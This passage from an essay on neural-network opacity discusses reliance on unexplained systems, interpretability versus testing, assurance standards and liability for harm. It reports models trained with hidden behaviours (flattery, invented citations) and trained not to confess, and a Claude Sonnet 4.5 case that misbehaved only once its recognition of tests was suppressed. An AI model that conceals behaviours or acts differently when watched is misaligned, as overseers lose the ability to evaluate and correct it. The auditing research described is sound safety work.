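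London replies that the network had correctly answered a different question, namely who dies under existing care. He wants hospitals to use each model only for the decision on which researchers have tested it, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants them to compare the model with current practice in trials on patients. Such a trial would probably have revealed the problem, but reading one weight revealed it sooner and without endangering any patient.

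The comparison with medicine gives less support than it seems to for relying on a system whose mechanism is unknown, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while an ordinary accuracy test measures whether a model's outputs match the labels in a file. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning about mechanisms in medicine, warns that a black box trained on one population can fail unnoticed in another, and that hospitals may be left with systems they cannot repair.

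Still, a belief about a mechanism is only as reliable as the evidence for it. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies were confident in what to expect, but they based their expectations on a mistaken theory. An engineer who thinks she knows how a network works should treat her expectation as a prediction to test, especially where a mistake would be serious.

### Whether looking inside finds faults that tests miss

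In late 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how much knowledge of a model's internals adds to ordinary testing. The best example of its value is still Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour appeared only after researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the misbehaviour, because the model would have recognised them too.

Larger comparisons have been less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the copies not to confess, then measured how often an AI investigator found the hidden behaviour. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the experiment it had one additional tool. It succeeded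 if one of its ten final guesses was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. It did not look inside the model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with only some of the copies. For copies that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but for copies that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. One tool meant to make the model more honest reduced the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%.

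Even with its best tool, the investigator missed many faults, and different methods missed different ones. Chat alone exposed a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, while summaries from an automatic testing program did so in only 37. But the summaries exposed a model that deferred too much to its users in 41 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone. This is a good reason to combine methods when looking for unknown faults.

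Planted faults may also be easier to see from the inside than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for odd behaviour in ordinary use and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code, saying that a function would return values from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced that to one in 30, because the model had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

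Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI the original conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this AI could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activity. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, which describes a model's activity in words, the output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

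This may explain why such tools did better with planted faults. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activity when no one has mentioned it in the conversation, and an investigator will notice it. When Gemma misreads code, the words that mislead it are in the text it was given, and the investigator has to work out which of them caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covered only causes that someone could check by editing the prompt, and that the predictor could not change anything inside the model. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case differed on both counts, because researchers in that case learned about the fault by altering the model's activity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that knowledge of internals is useless, but it does suggest that if a tool adds nothing in cases people can check, they should not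 rely on it when checking is impossible.

Testing a system's behaviour can also help us understand its mechanism. Gemma made the same mistake when the inputs were renamed "upper" and "lower", but not when they were renamed "multiplier" and "offset". This revealed that names suggesting a range mislead it, which is a piece of its mechanism.

### Matching the remedy to the source of the ignorance

Burrell distinguishes three reasons people may not know how a system works: they lack access to it, they lack the skill to understand it, or nobody can follow its mechanism. Each problem needs a different remedy. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder call it a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and note that its documentation suggests it is not especially complex. If so, the remedy is for the owner to disclose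 how it works, and research into the insides of neural networks would not help the defendant.

People who have access but cannot use it need training and better tools. In AuditBench, investigators sometimes failed even when a tool revealed useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigators used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a hypothesis. A regulator who receives a model's weights but has no staff who know how to use them will be in a similar position.

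The builders may also have made the system harder to understand than it had to be. Newman (2015) argued this about scientific simulations in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*. Humphreys had attributed their opacity to human limits, but Newman argued that simulations are often impossible to follow because developers neglect good software engineering. Programmers who take shortcuts build up "technical debt", saving time at first but later facing errors and code that is hard to maintain.

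Newman's argument applies well to everything around a trained network. Engineers decide whether to record the training data, label each version and write readable code for preparing the inputs. If nobody knows which data a model learned from because nobody kept a list, the ignorance comes from poor practice rather than from anything fundamental about learning.

Criticizing a programmer for tangled code is fair because programmers know how to write it more clearly. The criticism applies less well to a network's weights, because training sets them and engineers have no established practice for tidying them along the way. Engineers do choose what kind of network to train, however, and some designs are easier to read. Those designs are usually less capable or need more computing, so choosing another kind isn't necessarily careless, but the builder should be able to give reasons for the choice.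 A bank has no such reasons if it uses an unreadable network where a short list of rules would predict just as well.

If people still can't understand the system, they can restrict what it does. Wood and Rebera imagine a program that identifies threats for a security service and flags an unarmed man. If a guard decides what to do next, she can look at the video, see that he has no weapon and leave him alone. If the same program controls an autonomous weapon, the man may be dead before anyone notices the mistake. The mechanism is unknown in both cases, but an error does much less damage when a guard makes the decision.

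Wood and Rebera note that human oversight may fail because the overseer is too slow, as in high-speed financial trading, or defers too readily to the machine. They place much of their hope in users' trained judgment. That works best where the user can see the mistake, as when a guard sees that a man is unarmed. A bank clerk has no such way to check whether an applicant will repay a loan in five years.

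Any of these remedies needs a requirement that people can check. "The system must be explainable" is too vague because it doesn't say what must be explained or to whom. A better requirement for a bank might be that a refusal letter tells the applicant which changes would have led to approval. Another might be that a regulator can find out whether altering only an applicant's place of birth changes more than one decision in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 suitable pairs of applications would be enough to check this if none of the decisions changed, and she would not have to know anything else about the mechanism.

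### What assurance standards demand

In aviation, testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. Regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate this. They therefore also rely on evidence about how they built the system. For ordinary aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires them to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They cannot do this for a trained network, because no particular weight implements the requirement to recognise a runway.

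Under 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, developers have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and show that the system performs well on data it did not learn from. The guidance also calls for explanations, and distinguishes those that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots need. Under AMLAS, a method from the University of York, developers write an argument that a learned component is safe enough for its role, supported by evidence about its data, training, testing and deployment.

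Legal rules are less specific. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This leaves fairly open whether a system can be relied on when its mechanism is unknown. According to Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, the standard for expert evidence in American federal courts emphasises verified methods with known error rates.

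None of these standards requires a complete account of a network's mechanism, which hardly any developer of a large model could supply. They are closer to computational reliabilism, with some added requirements for explanation. Their most important requirement is that developers define the conditions of use, because an error rate measured under one set of conditions may be useless under another.

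### When "nobody could have known" is an excuse

If a system causes harm, its builder may say that nobody could have known it would. This is a claim about every possible observer, but usually the only evidence for it is that the builder's own engineers did not know, and they may not have looked very hard. The Ariane 5 engineers did not know that the software would fail, but they could have found out by checking one number.

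Wood and Rebera's argument seems to offer such a builder little help. They write that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. But one of their reasons for calling a system opaque in principle is that people do not yet know the relevant mathematics, which they could still learn later. Another is that the system sets part of its own program without a person overseeing the process. That was also true of the network that learned to add by rotation, and researchers explained most of it afterwards.

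Mathematical hardness results do not supply the proof either. They show at most that every efficient method fails on some network, but the builder would have to show that the relevant question about this particular network could not feasibly be answered. A reasonable standard is whether a competent team, with the tools available at the time and a budget proportionate to the danger, could have found the fault, because requiring the builder to rule out every conceivable observer would be unfair. The builder can support a claim that such a team could not have found it with records of what the engineers tested, what they left out and why.

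A successful proof might excuse the builder for not foreseeing a particular mistake, but the builder would still have to justify giving the system a job in which such a mistake could kill someone. A company that cannot predict how its system will behave in 1% of uses can still know that it has not tested those uses, and can work out what would happen if the system failed in all of them. Wood and Rebera point out that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if the user can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous.
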